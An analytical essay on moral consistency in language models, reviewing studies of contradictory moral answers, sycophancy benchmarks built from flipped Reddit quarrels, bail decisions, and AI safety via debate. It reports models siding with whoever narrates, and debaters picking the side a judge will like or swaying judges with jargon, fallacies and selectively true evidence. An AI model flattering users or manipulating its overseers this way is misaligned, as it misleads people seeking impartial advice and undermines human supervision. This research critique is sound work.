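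### Incomparability and parity

Sometimes neither option seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. Suppose the user who is choosing between two jobs thinks neither is better than the other. The new firm then raises its offer by £500 a year. The improved offer is better than the original one, so if the original offer and the old job were equally good, the improved offer would be better than the old job. Yet the user may reasonably still think neither job is better. This *small-improvement argument* suggests that the original offer and the old job were not equally good.

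One explanation is that the jobs are incomparable, as Joseph Raz would say. Broome thinks it may instead be vague which is better, and a sceptic can say that the user doesn't know. Ruth Chang argues that comparable things can be better, worse, equally good, or related in a fourth way, which she calls being *on a par*. Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than some terrible painter, so the two are comparable. A series of slightly better painters could link that painter to Michelangelo, and Chang thinks no such small difference could make a painter incomparable with Mozart. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even if neither was more creative and they were not equally so. Critics who accept vagueness doubt that every step in the series preserves comparability.

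If honesty and loyalty are on a par in Maya's situation, both of the original statements are false. But she could say "I'll put honesty first" on Monday and "I'll put loyalty first" on Thursday without contradicting herself, because she would be reporting a choice, not claiming that either mattered more. An adviser who recommends a different job each day also makes no false comparison if each recommendation means only "This is a reasonable choice" and not "This is better".

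Unlike equality, parity is not transitive. The improved offer is on a par with the old job, and the old job is on a par with the original offer, but the improved offer is better than the original one. These judgments would contradict each other if "on a par" meant "equally good", but it does not. Acting on reversals can still cost the user money. A user could reasonably turn down the improved offer for the old job, then later reasonably leave the old job for the new firm on its original terms, and end up £500 a year worse off than if they had accepted the improved offer.

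## What consistency tests have found in models' moral answers

Researchers who test language models for moral consistency usually report the percentage of inconsistent answers. Published figures range from 5% to almost 100%, partly because the tests count different things. Some count opposite verdicts on the same act, while others count pairs of answers that could both be true, such as telling each person in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong.

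### Thirty-six prompts and three small models

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, used four scenarios to test whether a model can apply one ethical theory consistently. In one, someone tells their mother, who has late-stage dementia, that her dead husband is at the grocery store. In the others, a library manager divides a small budget between busy and quiet branches, a hospital director funds care for ten dying children instead of screening that would save 50 adults a year, and a manager considers dismissing a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken the rules.

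Each of the four scenarios had nine prompts, three for each of three moral theories. Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism by their effect on overall well-being, and virtue ethics by the character they express. Each prompt hinted at a theory without naming it and ended with "Is this morally correct?" All 36 prompts went to three small open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

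Nokhiz and colleagues then translated the 108 answers into formulas of modal logic, partly with Google's Gemini and partly with human annotators. They compared answers only when the model, scenario and theory were the same. Each model gave three answers per scenario and theory, which makes three pairs per model and nine across the three models. The table shows how many of these pairs they judged to conflict.

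| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother with dementia | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Library budget | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Hospital budget | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Remorseful employee | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All | 9 of 36 | 7 of 36 | 3 of 36 |

The contradiction rate of "up to 78%" in the paper's abstract comes from the top left cell, where seven of nine pairs were contradictory. The rate is 25% for deontology as a whole and 18% overall (19 of 108 pairs). Llama produced ten of the 19. With so few pairs, one or two different judgments by the annotators would change most of these figures noticeably, so it matters how they decided whether a pair was contradictory.

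### The dementia example

The published example from the dementia scenario compares two of Llama's answers. One prompt describes lying to the mother as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and the other describes telling her the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect her. Each asks whether the act it describes is morally correct. Because the prompts ask about opposite acts, a "yes" to one and a "no" to the other would be consistent, and a "yes" to both might mean only that either act is permissible.

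Llama gave neither a yes nor a no. Its first answer was that the correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. Its second was that correctness depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on considering the long term. Nokhiz and colleagues translated these as

M ↔ B and M ↔ O(W & E),

where M stands for the choice being morally correct, B for motivations and consequences being the basis of the decision, and W & E for doing the weighing and considering the long term. From these they inferred B ↔ O(W & E), and objected that it equates a description with an obligation.

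That is an odd thing to believe, but it isn't a contradiction. Both formulas are true whenever M, B and O(W & E) are all true, and also whenever all three are false. The complete translations of the two answers contain eleven formulas, which are also compatible. All eleven are true if the mother hears the lie and not the truth, the lie is not a straightforward violation of duty, and everything else the formulas mention is the case.

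The translation also makes the answers look more closely related than they are. M is about lying in the first answer and, if Llama was answering the question, about telling the truth in the second. If each had its own letter, B ↔ O(W & E) would no longer follow. "Depends on" also does not mean "if and only if". Whether you need an umbrella depends on the weather, but that does not mean you need one if and only if there is weather.

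### The library and the employee

The library example comes closer to a contradiction. Nokhiz and colleagues interpreted one of Llama's answers as meaning that funding the smaller branches (S) is obligatory, and another as meaning that favouring the busy ones (B) is permissible. If the budget cannot cover both, OS implies O¬B by closure, as in the argument about Sartre's student. PB means ¬O¬B, so the two claims contradict each other.

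It is doubtful that Llama made both claims. The first answer opens by calling funding for the smaller branches "morally justifiable", which only permits it, though it later calls this the morally correct decision. The second answer says favouring the busy branches could be justifiable from a utilitarian perspective, but recommends a more equitable approach that serves every branch. The published formula for the supposed permission is also wrong for the purpose, because it uses the symbol for possibility (◇) instead of the one for permission. It can be possible for the manager to favour the busy branches even if the manager is obliged not to.

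A more serious problem is that the two prompts describe different facts. In one, the smaller branches serve people with no alternatives, and the gain to them outweighs the convenience of city dwellers. In the other, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. A utilitarian ought to favour the smaller branches in the first case and may well favour the busy ones in the second. A model that gave the same verdict both times would look consistent in this test while ignoring the outcomes that matter under the theory it was supposedly applying. Nokhiz and colleagues themselves suggest that the conflicts under utilitarianism may come from differences in the utilities that the prompts imply.

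In the employee example, Llama first answered that dismissal may be the only correct option if the company values strict adherence to policy. Later it answered that exploring alternatives before deciding is crucial. The two answers conflict only if upholding the policy means not exploring alternatives, but a manager could explore them, find none and then uphold the policy. Oddly, the results for this scenario under virtue ethics list no conflicts for Llama, so the example is not one of the 19.

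I would therefore not read 18% as a rate of contradiction. The examples suggest that a small model stresses whichever duty or virtue the prompt has just mentioned. It may still be applying one theory, since a deontologist like W. D. Ross recognises both a duty of honesty and a duty to prevent harm. A better test would keep the different preambles but end every dementia prompt with "Is it permissible to lie to her?" If the facts stayed the same, a "yes" and a "no" would contradict each other.

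### "Not at fault", told to both sides

Larger studies have used perspective-flipped pairs, in which researchers give a model the same interpersonal conflict twice, told once by each party. The stories come from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was to blame. The two main verdicts are "You're the Asshole" (YTA) and "Not the Asshole" (NTA).

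*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,591 such pairs in its benchmark for sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter and agree with users. The researchers started with 2,000 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster. GPT-4o then selected the stories in which the other person was clearly in the wrong and rewrote each from that person's point of view. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother after the mother said "you know nothing". In the flipped version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o cleared both of them, while Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared the daughter and blamed the mother.

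The researchers told each of 11 models to output only YTA or NTA, and counted the pairs in which both narrators got NTA. On average, this happened in 48% of pairs. The rate was lowest for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini (15%), followed by GPT-5 (22%), and highest for Llama-3-8B (68%).

If a model tells a daughter "You are not at fault" and tells her mother the same, both verdicts can be true because they are about different people. For example, two friends may each wait an hour at a different café because a text message was never delivered, and neither has done anything wrong. The verdicts conflict only if we add the premise that at least one party is at fault. This premise has some support for the pairs in *ELEPHANT*, since the forum had cleared one party and GPT-4o judged the other to be clearly wrong. But it is still a judgment about each quarrel, and someone can reject it without being inconsistent.

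When a model must answer either YTA or NTA, its answer doesn't show whether it would have rejected both labels. The forum has two more verdicts, one for disputes in which nobody is to blame and one for those in which everybody is. A model that would have chosen "nobody" can only express this by answering NTA to both narrators, which the benchmark scores as sycophancy, while one that would have chosen "everybody" answers YTA to both and gets a perfect score.

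The two narrators may also have given the model different facts. Wang audited the flipped posts in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (2026) and found that 52% had lost important details in the automatic rewriting. If the mother's version leaves out the insult, a model that clears her may be judging correctly on what it was given. Restricting the test to faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though Wang still found the remaining rate substantial. This was a five-week course project on DeepSeek models, so the size of the correction may differ elsewhere.

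The published instruction for rewriting the posts raises another doubt, because it tells GPT-4o to change "Am I the asshole" into a question about whether the other person wronged the narrator. In a flipped post, that other person is the original poster, so two NTAs would be the same verdict on the same person. However, the flipped examples that Cheng and colleagues discuss ask about the new narrator, as intended, so the instruction may have had little effect on the count.

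### Evidence of siding with the narrator

Despite these problems, the pattern is evidence that models favor the person asking. A single pair is weak evidence, because the model's answers may reflect a consistent judgment that nobody was to blame. For Llama-3-8B, however, that judgment would have to apply to about 68% of a set of quarrels selected because one party seemed clearly in the wrong. A tendency to accept the narrator's account is a simpler explanation, and it also fits the results when models could write full replies. On average, those replies accepted both narrators' framing of the story in 76% of pairs and offered emotional validation to both in 60%.

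An adviser can consistently validate two people who have quarrelled, as a good friend of both might. Accepting both people's framings is more worrying, because each framing often contains assumptions about the other person. If a daughter assumes that her mother meant to hurt her, and the mother assumes that she herself was only being frank, an adviser who accepts each assumption in turn has accepted contradictory claims.

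One of the benchmark's experiments complicates this explanation. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute. If the models had cleared both sides only to please the user, they should have done so much less often with these prompts, but they did not.

| Model | Both cleared, first person | Both cleared, third person | Both framings accepted, first person | Both framings accepted, third person |
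|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 74% | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 64% | 80% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 68% | 80% | 4% |

The full replies changed a great deal, while the one-word verdicts hardly changed. Part of the change in the full replies may be an artefact of the scoring, since a scorer looking for deference to the user will find less of it when the user is absent from the story. Because the verdicts stayed nearly the same, they may reflect a bias towards whoever tells the story, or a general tendency to avoid answering YTA, more than deference to the user. The effect is much the same for someone who wants an impartial opinion on their own quarrel, because that person is normally both the narrator and the user.

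We could separate these explanations by asking the model twice whether the mother was at fault, first using the daughter's account and then the mother's. A model that sides with the narrator would answer "yes" and then "no", while one that is reluctant to blame anyone would answer "no" both times. If the two accounts contain the same facts, the first pair of answers is a strict contradiction and the second is consistent.

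### The same model in an app and through a developer interface

Most such tests send their prompts through an application programming interface (API), the channel software developers use. The public mostly uses apps and websites, where the company may add its own instructions. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four models 1,000 of the flipped pairs through both channels in the spring of 2026, again allowing only YTA or NTA as answers.

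| Model | Both cleared, API | Both cleared, app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the models cleared both sides more often in the app than through the API, while DeepSeek did so much less often. Random variation does not explain the differences. When Klem and Peters repeated the API test at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, DeepSeek's rate rose to 88.9% and the rates for Claude and Gemini barely changed. ChatGPT did not offer the setting.

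The researchers suggest that the instructions companies add to their apps make the replies warmer and therefore more sycophantic, and that DeepSeek's reversal may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. The second suggestion seems weak to me, since the same company runs the API, where the model had by far the highest rate of the four. Whatever the cause, a considered opinion about who was to blame in a quarrel should not depend on whether someone asks through the app or the API.

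These results also contain real contradictions that the headline figures don't include. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the API and in 43.0% through the app. So in at least 39% of the pairs, the two channels gave opposite verdicts on at least one of the two posts, even though the narrator, text and question were the same. If NTA just means "not YTA", and verdicts on blame can be true at all, one of those verdicts is true and the other is false.

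The same thing happened on a smaller scale within each app. Klem and Peters submitted every post to the apps three times, in fresh conversations, and the result for each pair stayed the same in 91.4% of cases. In the other 8.6%, at least one post got NTA in one conversation and YTA in another. They report this as a check on the stability of their measurements, but for someone looking for contradictions it is more useful than the share of quarrels in which both parties were cleared.

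Wang found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3, which answers directly. Changing the prompt had the most effect when the model was already uncertain. R1's written reasoning also suggested that several different behaviours can lead to the same label. For example, a model may answer NTA because it has reasoned that nobody is to blame, or merely because it accepts the narrator's account.

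### Where the pattern appears in training

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, fine-tuning it on example conversations, and then training it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Many researchers have blamed this last stage, preference training, for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found some support for that view in preference datasets, where the preferred answers were slightly more validating and less direct than the rejected ones.

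Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the explanation on three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the models already scored at least 92% as high after fine-tuning on conversations as they did after preference training. The table shows how often the models cleared both narrators of a flipped pair.

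| Model family | Base model | After fine-tuning on conversations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.1% | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 76.3% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Preference training raised the rate by a few points in two families and lowered it considerably in the third, SmolLM3. Part of that fall may be spurious, because SmolLM3 often failed to give a verdict, and Yang and colleagues counted those failures as non-sycophantic. They also point out that much of the conversation data came from larger models that had already had preference training, so human preferences may have had an indirect influence.

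The sycophancy score can mean little by itself, because a model can score high or low without judging the post. Yang and colleagues note that the base models write nearly the same label whatever the post contains. SmolLM3's base model almost always answers YTA, so it looks free of sycophancy, while OLMo's almost always answers NTA, so it looks extremely sycophantic.

Something similar may be true of the final version of Tülu, which cleared both parties in 99.7% of pairs. It also cleared the author in 99.4% of a separate set of posts where the forum had found the author at fault. A model that always answers NTA never contradicts itself, but its answers imply that nobody who writes to the forum is ever to blame, which is almost certainly wrong.

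### Worse records and lighter decisions

Fluri and colleagues, who developed the general framework for testing models when nobody can verify their answers, avoided some of these difficulties in a test of bail decisions. They asked a language model whether to grant bail in 1,560 cases, then asked again after making only the suspect's criminal record worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on the worse one.

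The model denied bail to a suspect with a milder record and granted it to one with a worse record. These decisions contradict each other given the premise that, other things being equal, a worse record never strengthens the case for bail, though not by their meaning alone, since they concern different records. If the model was right to deny bail on the milder record, it should also have denied it on the worse one. At least one of the decisions was therefore wrong, and we can tell this without knowing whether the suspect should have been released.

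This premise is much weaker than the one behind the flipped pairs. To call two NTA verdicts incompatible, we have to assume that someone was at fault in that quarrel. The bail test requires only an ordering of suspects. A strict judge who jails anyone with two earlier convictions and a lenient one who allows five will disagree about many suspects, but both will pass the test and would presumably accept the premise.

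Even someone who doubts there is a fact about who deserves bail can object to the 78 decisions. A suspect who stays in jail could complain that a more serious record would have got them out, and no reasonable standard for granting bail would justify that.

The check detects only reversals in the wrong direction, so a model that denied bail to everyone would pass, as would one that set a cruel or foolish threshold. Some of the 78 may also be noise. If the model's answer on a borderline case varies from one request to the next, a few decisions will reverse by chance. The model would have treated those suspects arbitrarily, but that wouldn't show that it is more lenient toward serious offenders. Repeating each request several times, as Klem and Peters did with the flipped posts, would help show which reversals are due to chance.

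### Wording, language and length

An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), found models more consistent than these results might suggest. It put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to models that are now long out of date, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o. It measured how similar a model's answers were across paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into Chinese, German and Japanese. The models were fairly consistent on all four measures, and more so on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia.

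Different answers are clearer evidence of a contradiction on some of these four measures than on others. Opposite answers to exact paraphrases contradict each other, but opposite answers to two different questions about euthanasia may not, because someone can support it for the terminally ill and oppose it for people with depression. Translation is meant to preserve the question but can change its meaning. The German word "Euthanasie" recalls the Nazi killing programme, and Germans who discuss assisted dying usually say "Sterbehilfe". A model that answers differently depending on which word the translator chose may have understood both questions correctly.

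The length of the answer also affects the results. When GPT-5 had to answer in one word, it cleared both narrators in only 22% of the pairs in *ELEPHANT*. In full replies to the same posts, it accepted both narrators' framing in 81%. Both figures can be right because a reply can accept someone's description of events and still conclude that they behaved badly. But a tester who saw only the one-word answers would think GPT-5 far more even-handed than a tester who read the full replies would. A full reply can also attach a condition to its verdict, such as "if she had already apologised". A one-word answer leaves the condition out, so two one-word answers may conflict where the full replies would not.

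Rewording a yes-or-no question can reverse a model's moral advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and people two-option moral dilemmas, varying the wording so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes not acting. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both versions, so their advice changed with the wording. The people showed no such bias. The effect also appeared with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, and a comparison of models before and after fine-tuning suggested that it comes from training them as chatbots.

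The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. This is not an inconsistency, because someone can consistently hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The bias towards "no" is harder to classify. Suppose a model answers "No" when a user asks "Should I report my colleague?" and "No" again in another session when the user asks "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" If each "no" merely denies an obligation, the answers (¬OA and ¬O¬A) are compatible and mean that either choice is acceptable.

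Few users would understand them that way, because people normally hear "no", like "you shouldn't", as advice against the act. The user is then advised against both reporting (O¬A) and keeping quiet (OA). These answers are in practical conflict and, in the standard logic of obligation, are contraries. Two noes are worse still when the question asks the model for a decision, as in "Do you report your colleague?", because they describe someone who neither reports the colleague nor refrains from doing so. A test that allows only "yes" and "no" cannot show which of these the model meant, but adding "either would be acceptable" as a third option would at least let the model give the consistent answer.

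## Debates about what ought to be done

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using conflicting recommendations to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, an honest debater has the advantage even when the judge could not have found the answer alone. The claim is easiest to understand for questions of fact, but the paper's main example is a request for advice.

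### Alaska or Bali

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers "Alaska", and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

How long a passport takes is a matter of fact. Warmth, however, counts in Bali's favour only because the judge likes warm places. Irving and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the judge can rank any two destinations. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after she answers x and Bob answers y. Alice can be sure of winning this short debate if

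∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some destination x that the judge will favour whatever Bob replies. Her best strategy is then to name the best destination, by the judge's own ranking.

There may be no destination that beats every alternative if the judge's preferences form a cycle. Suppose the only options are Alaska, Bali and Hawaii, and the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii. Bob can then beat any answer Alice opens with, so whoever speaks second wins. The judge may also be unable to compare two places, in which case Irving and colleagues would let Alice argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. To defeat her, Bob would need to find an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

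### Whose positions conflict

Alice and Bob make incompatible recommendations, but this does not show whether either system is consistent, just as a disagreement between opposing barristers does not show that either is confused. The same is true when both debaters are copies of one model, a common setup because developers can train a model by having it debate itself. A checker that compared everything the model wrote would find a conflict in nearly every debate.

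A conflict within one debater's argument is different. If Alice recommends Alaska, her opponent counters with Bali, and Alice replies "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Irving and colleagues think she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. "Alaska is the best choice" and "Hawaii is the best choice" can't both be true, so Alice was wrong at least once. Hawaii might still be the best holiday, though, so her defeat is a poor guide to where to go. Irving and colleagues accept this because they expect fully trained debaters to open with their best answer.

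Making debaters commit to an answer helped in one experiment, where the judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels that the debaters revealed. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit. But a debater can offer a fallback argument without changing their answer. It is consistent to say, "Closing the street will help the shops, and even if it doesn't, it will save lives."

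A model may also argue in a debate against a view it expressed earlier. Suppose a model says, when asked directly, that a teacher should report a pupil for cheating, and then argues in a debate that the teacher should let it go. If researchers assigned it that side, the speech is not evidence of what the model would recommend to a teacher. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly treat appeals to values such as safety or fairness in AI-generated debates as features of the text, not as signs of what the model believes.

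A model's speech in a debate is better evidence of what it would recommend if the model chose its side. In the original proposal, debaters choose their answers freely and may even defend the same one, so neither has to lie. But a model that chooses a side in order to win may not choose the one it would recommend.

### What a correct answer would be

If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" means the same for morality as for passports, but it is harder to believe. Debaters make a question easier by narrowing their disagreement to something the judge can check, such as the delivery time in the passport example. When keeping a promise conflicts with protecting someone, they may instead reach a moral premise that the judge can only accept or reject. If the judge is wrong about that premise, the honest debater can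 lose despite arguing well. Irving and colleagues themselves doubt whether debaters can persuade people to give up "initially wrong moral sentiments".

Alternatively, the correct answer may be the one the judge would give after reflection, with all relevant knowledge, unlimited time and no biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) considers it as a definition of what AI systems should aim for. This definition suits the holiday example well. In that paper's version, one debater says that Bali is too hot and the other replies, "You prefer too hot to too cold." The judge is in a good position to know whether this is true and can easily catch a debater who lies about the judge's preferences.

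Reflection may not lead to a single answer. A judge might end up giving more weight to safety after hearing first about road deaths, but more weight to freedom after hearing first about police surveillance. If both outcomes are legitimate, debaters can honestly defend opposite answers, and honesty gives neither an advantage.

We also can't replace the reflective verdict with whatever the judge decides at the end of the debate, because the winner would then be right by definition, even if it had won by flattering or frightening the judge.

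A third possibility is that the correct answer is the one judges agree on. This works for some customs. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a game in which one player entrusts money to another, and how much the second player should return depends on what their community expects. An honest debater can then appeal to the community's expectations, which a survey would confirm.

We usually consult several judges because we think the majority is more likely to be right. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this when the judges decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If five independent judges each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to 32%. The theorem assumes that a right answer exists before anyone votes. If the vote itself made an answer right, the minority could never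 be right, and debaters would do best to find out what most judges already thought.

### Arguing for and against a prior view

Whichever of these accounts is right, nobody has an answer key for moral questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that didn't need one in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They pointed out that a liar believes that what they are saying is false, so they could test whether models debate better when they defend views they already hold.

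The researchers started with 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. Four models answered each question five times and then answered a paraphrase. The researchers discarded every question where rewording changed any model's answer, leaving 145. They also told the models not to be neutral, so a model had to pick one option even if it would otherwise have called both acceptable. The "prior beliefs" they describe are therefore stable answers to forced choices.

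The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater spoke three times. Before some debates, the researchers asked a model which side it wanted to defend and described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's prior view. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might have to persuade a vindictive judge.

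All four models switched sides much more often when they had a description of the judge's personality than when they knew nothing about the judge. This resembles the way assistants side with users who ask for personal advice, but it isn't an inconsistency, because the models were instructed to win. It also doesn't show that switching helps, because the real judge didn't have the described personality and was instructed to be objective.

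The switching is still worrying for debate as a training method. If the correct answer is the one the judge would give after reflection, a debater that defends the judge's current opinion is right only when reflection wouldn't change that opinion. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters free to pick their answer would pick the true one, but these models picked the answer they predicted the judge would like.

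Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

In debates where both sides wrote each round's argument at the same time, o3 had a rating of +110.7 and Gemini −88.3, which predicts that o3 would beat Gemini about 76% of the time; it won 80%. Carro and colleagues then rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its prior view and debates in which it argued against that view. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their prior views. The researchers took this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

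A simpler explanation is that the judge's own opinion probably decided many of the debates, since it chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were debating. The debaters also seem to have shared many opinions. For example, they put the law first whenever obeying it conflicted with keeping a promise. If the judge agreed with them, a debater defending its prior view was usually also defending the judge's. A better test would compare two models defending the *same* side of a question, only one of which had favoured that side beforehand.

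The last result looks paradoxical because the two judges assessed different things, one the quality of single arguments and the other which side was right. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for the debater's prior view and one against it. It tended to rate the argument against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, picked the side it thought was right after a whole debate. Someone can admire a clear argument for letting a cheating pupil off and still think the teacher should report the cheating.

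Speaking order also mattered. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in all but one pairing. If a verdict on what someone ought to do changes with the order of the speakers, it is hard to see that verdict as the result of reflection.

### Debates about disputed facts

Two studies with human judges had more encouraging results, but they tested only questions of fact. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic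 aircraft. About half of these judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Both studies assigned the debaters' sides and compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

| Claims | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
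| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate may not improve moral judgments in the same way. These figures count how many judges moved towards an answer the researchers already knew. If a judge changes from "Masks should be compulsory" to "Masks should be optional", no answer key shows whether that is an improvement. Even a judge who is right about how well masks work could reasonably hold either view.

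The 2026 study also gives a reason for caution about experiments with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Human judges might therefore respond differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku to the moral debates it judged.

Its results for groups are relevant to the idea that agreement makes an answer correct. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when similar judges discussed a question, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In diverse groups, the reverse happened. Agreement after a discussion may therefore reflect the makeup of the group more than the correctness of the answer.

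Much other recent work on debate uses questions with checkable answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, includes instructions for a judge to assess mathematical answers on correctness alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) limits its tests to verifiable domains.

For value questions, researchers can sometimes use a partial standard instead. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests debates about whether to call a job applicant for an interview. We may not know whether an employer should call a particular applicant, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on whether the applicant's name sounds Black or white. The test of bail decisions used the same kind of partial standard.

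### Rhetoric and selective truth

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) showed that style can sway judges even when the facts stay the same. AI debaters argued about who was guilty in detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. In some versions, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. These techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. This result may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

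The same method would work for moral questions. Liu and colleagues needed to know the culprit to measure the judges' accuracy, but not to measure whether rhetoric changed their verdicts. Researchers could give two groups of judges the same arguments for and against reporting a colleague, add jargon to one side for one group, and compare the verdicts. A difference would show that the judges were responding to something other than the reasons.

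A debater can also influence a judge without fallacies or false statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and picks true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but may also blame the maintenance crew, even though the debate was not about who was at fault.

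Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a formal debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities. That side can shift each report by an amount Δ too small for the opponent to challenge. Over T rounds, the information these shifts give the judge about the hidden topic grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until there is nothing left to reveal. They propose letting the opponent challenge the average shift over many rounds as well as single reports. Their theorems concern what else the judge learns, not whether the verdict is wrong. But if the next question is whether the city should sue the maintenance firm, a judge who sat through the first debate may already favour one side.

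### Closing a street to cars

Suppose two systems debate whether a town should close its high street to cars. The table lists their main disagreements.

| For closing it | Against closing it | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cars injured eleven people on the street last year. | Nine of those injuries happened at a junction that would stay open. | Both claims, in police records |
| Closing it would prevent injuries. | Drivers would use School Lane and injure people there. | What happened in similar towns, but not what will happen in this one |
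| Preventing two injuries a year is worth a ten-minute detour. | It isn't, because thousands of drivers would lose that time every day. | The length of the detour and the number of drivers, but not which matters more |
| The council promised to make the street safer. | It also promised to hold a vote first. | What the council promised, but not which promise should give way |

In the first row, both claims may be true. The figure of eleven injuries is misleading without the detail about the junction, which an opponent who knows the records can supply. Debate works well here because the judge only has to look up what the opponent points out.

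Suppose a debater argues for closing a street by citing eleven injuries, but the records show ten. Irving and colleagues want the judge to rule against a debater if any one of their arguments is flawed. This rule suits a mathematical proof, where one false step invalidates the whole argument, but the case for closing the street is hardly weaker with ten injuries than with eleven. For arguments that combine several pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

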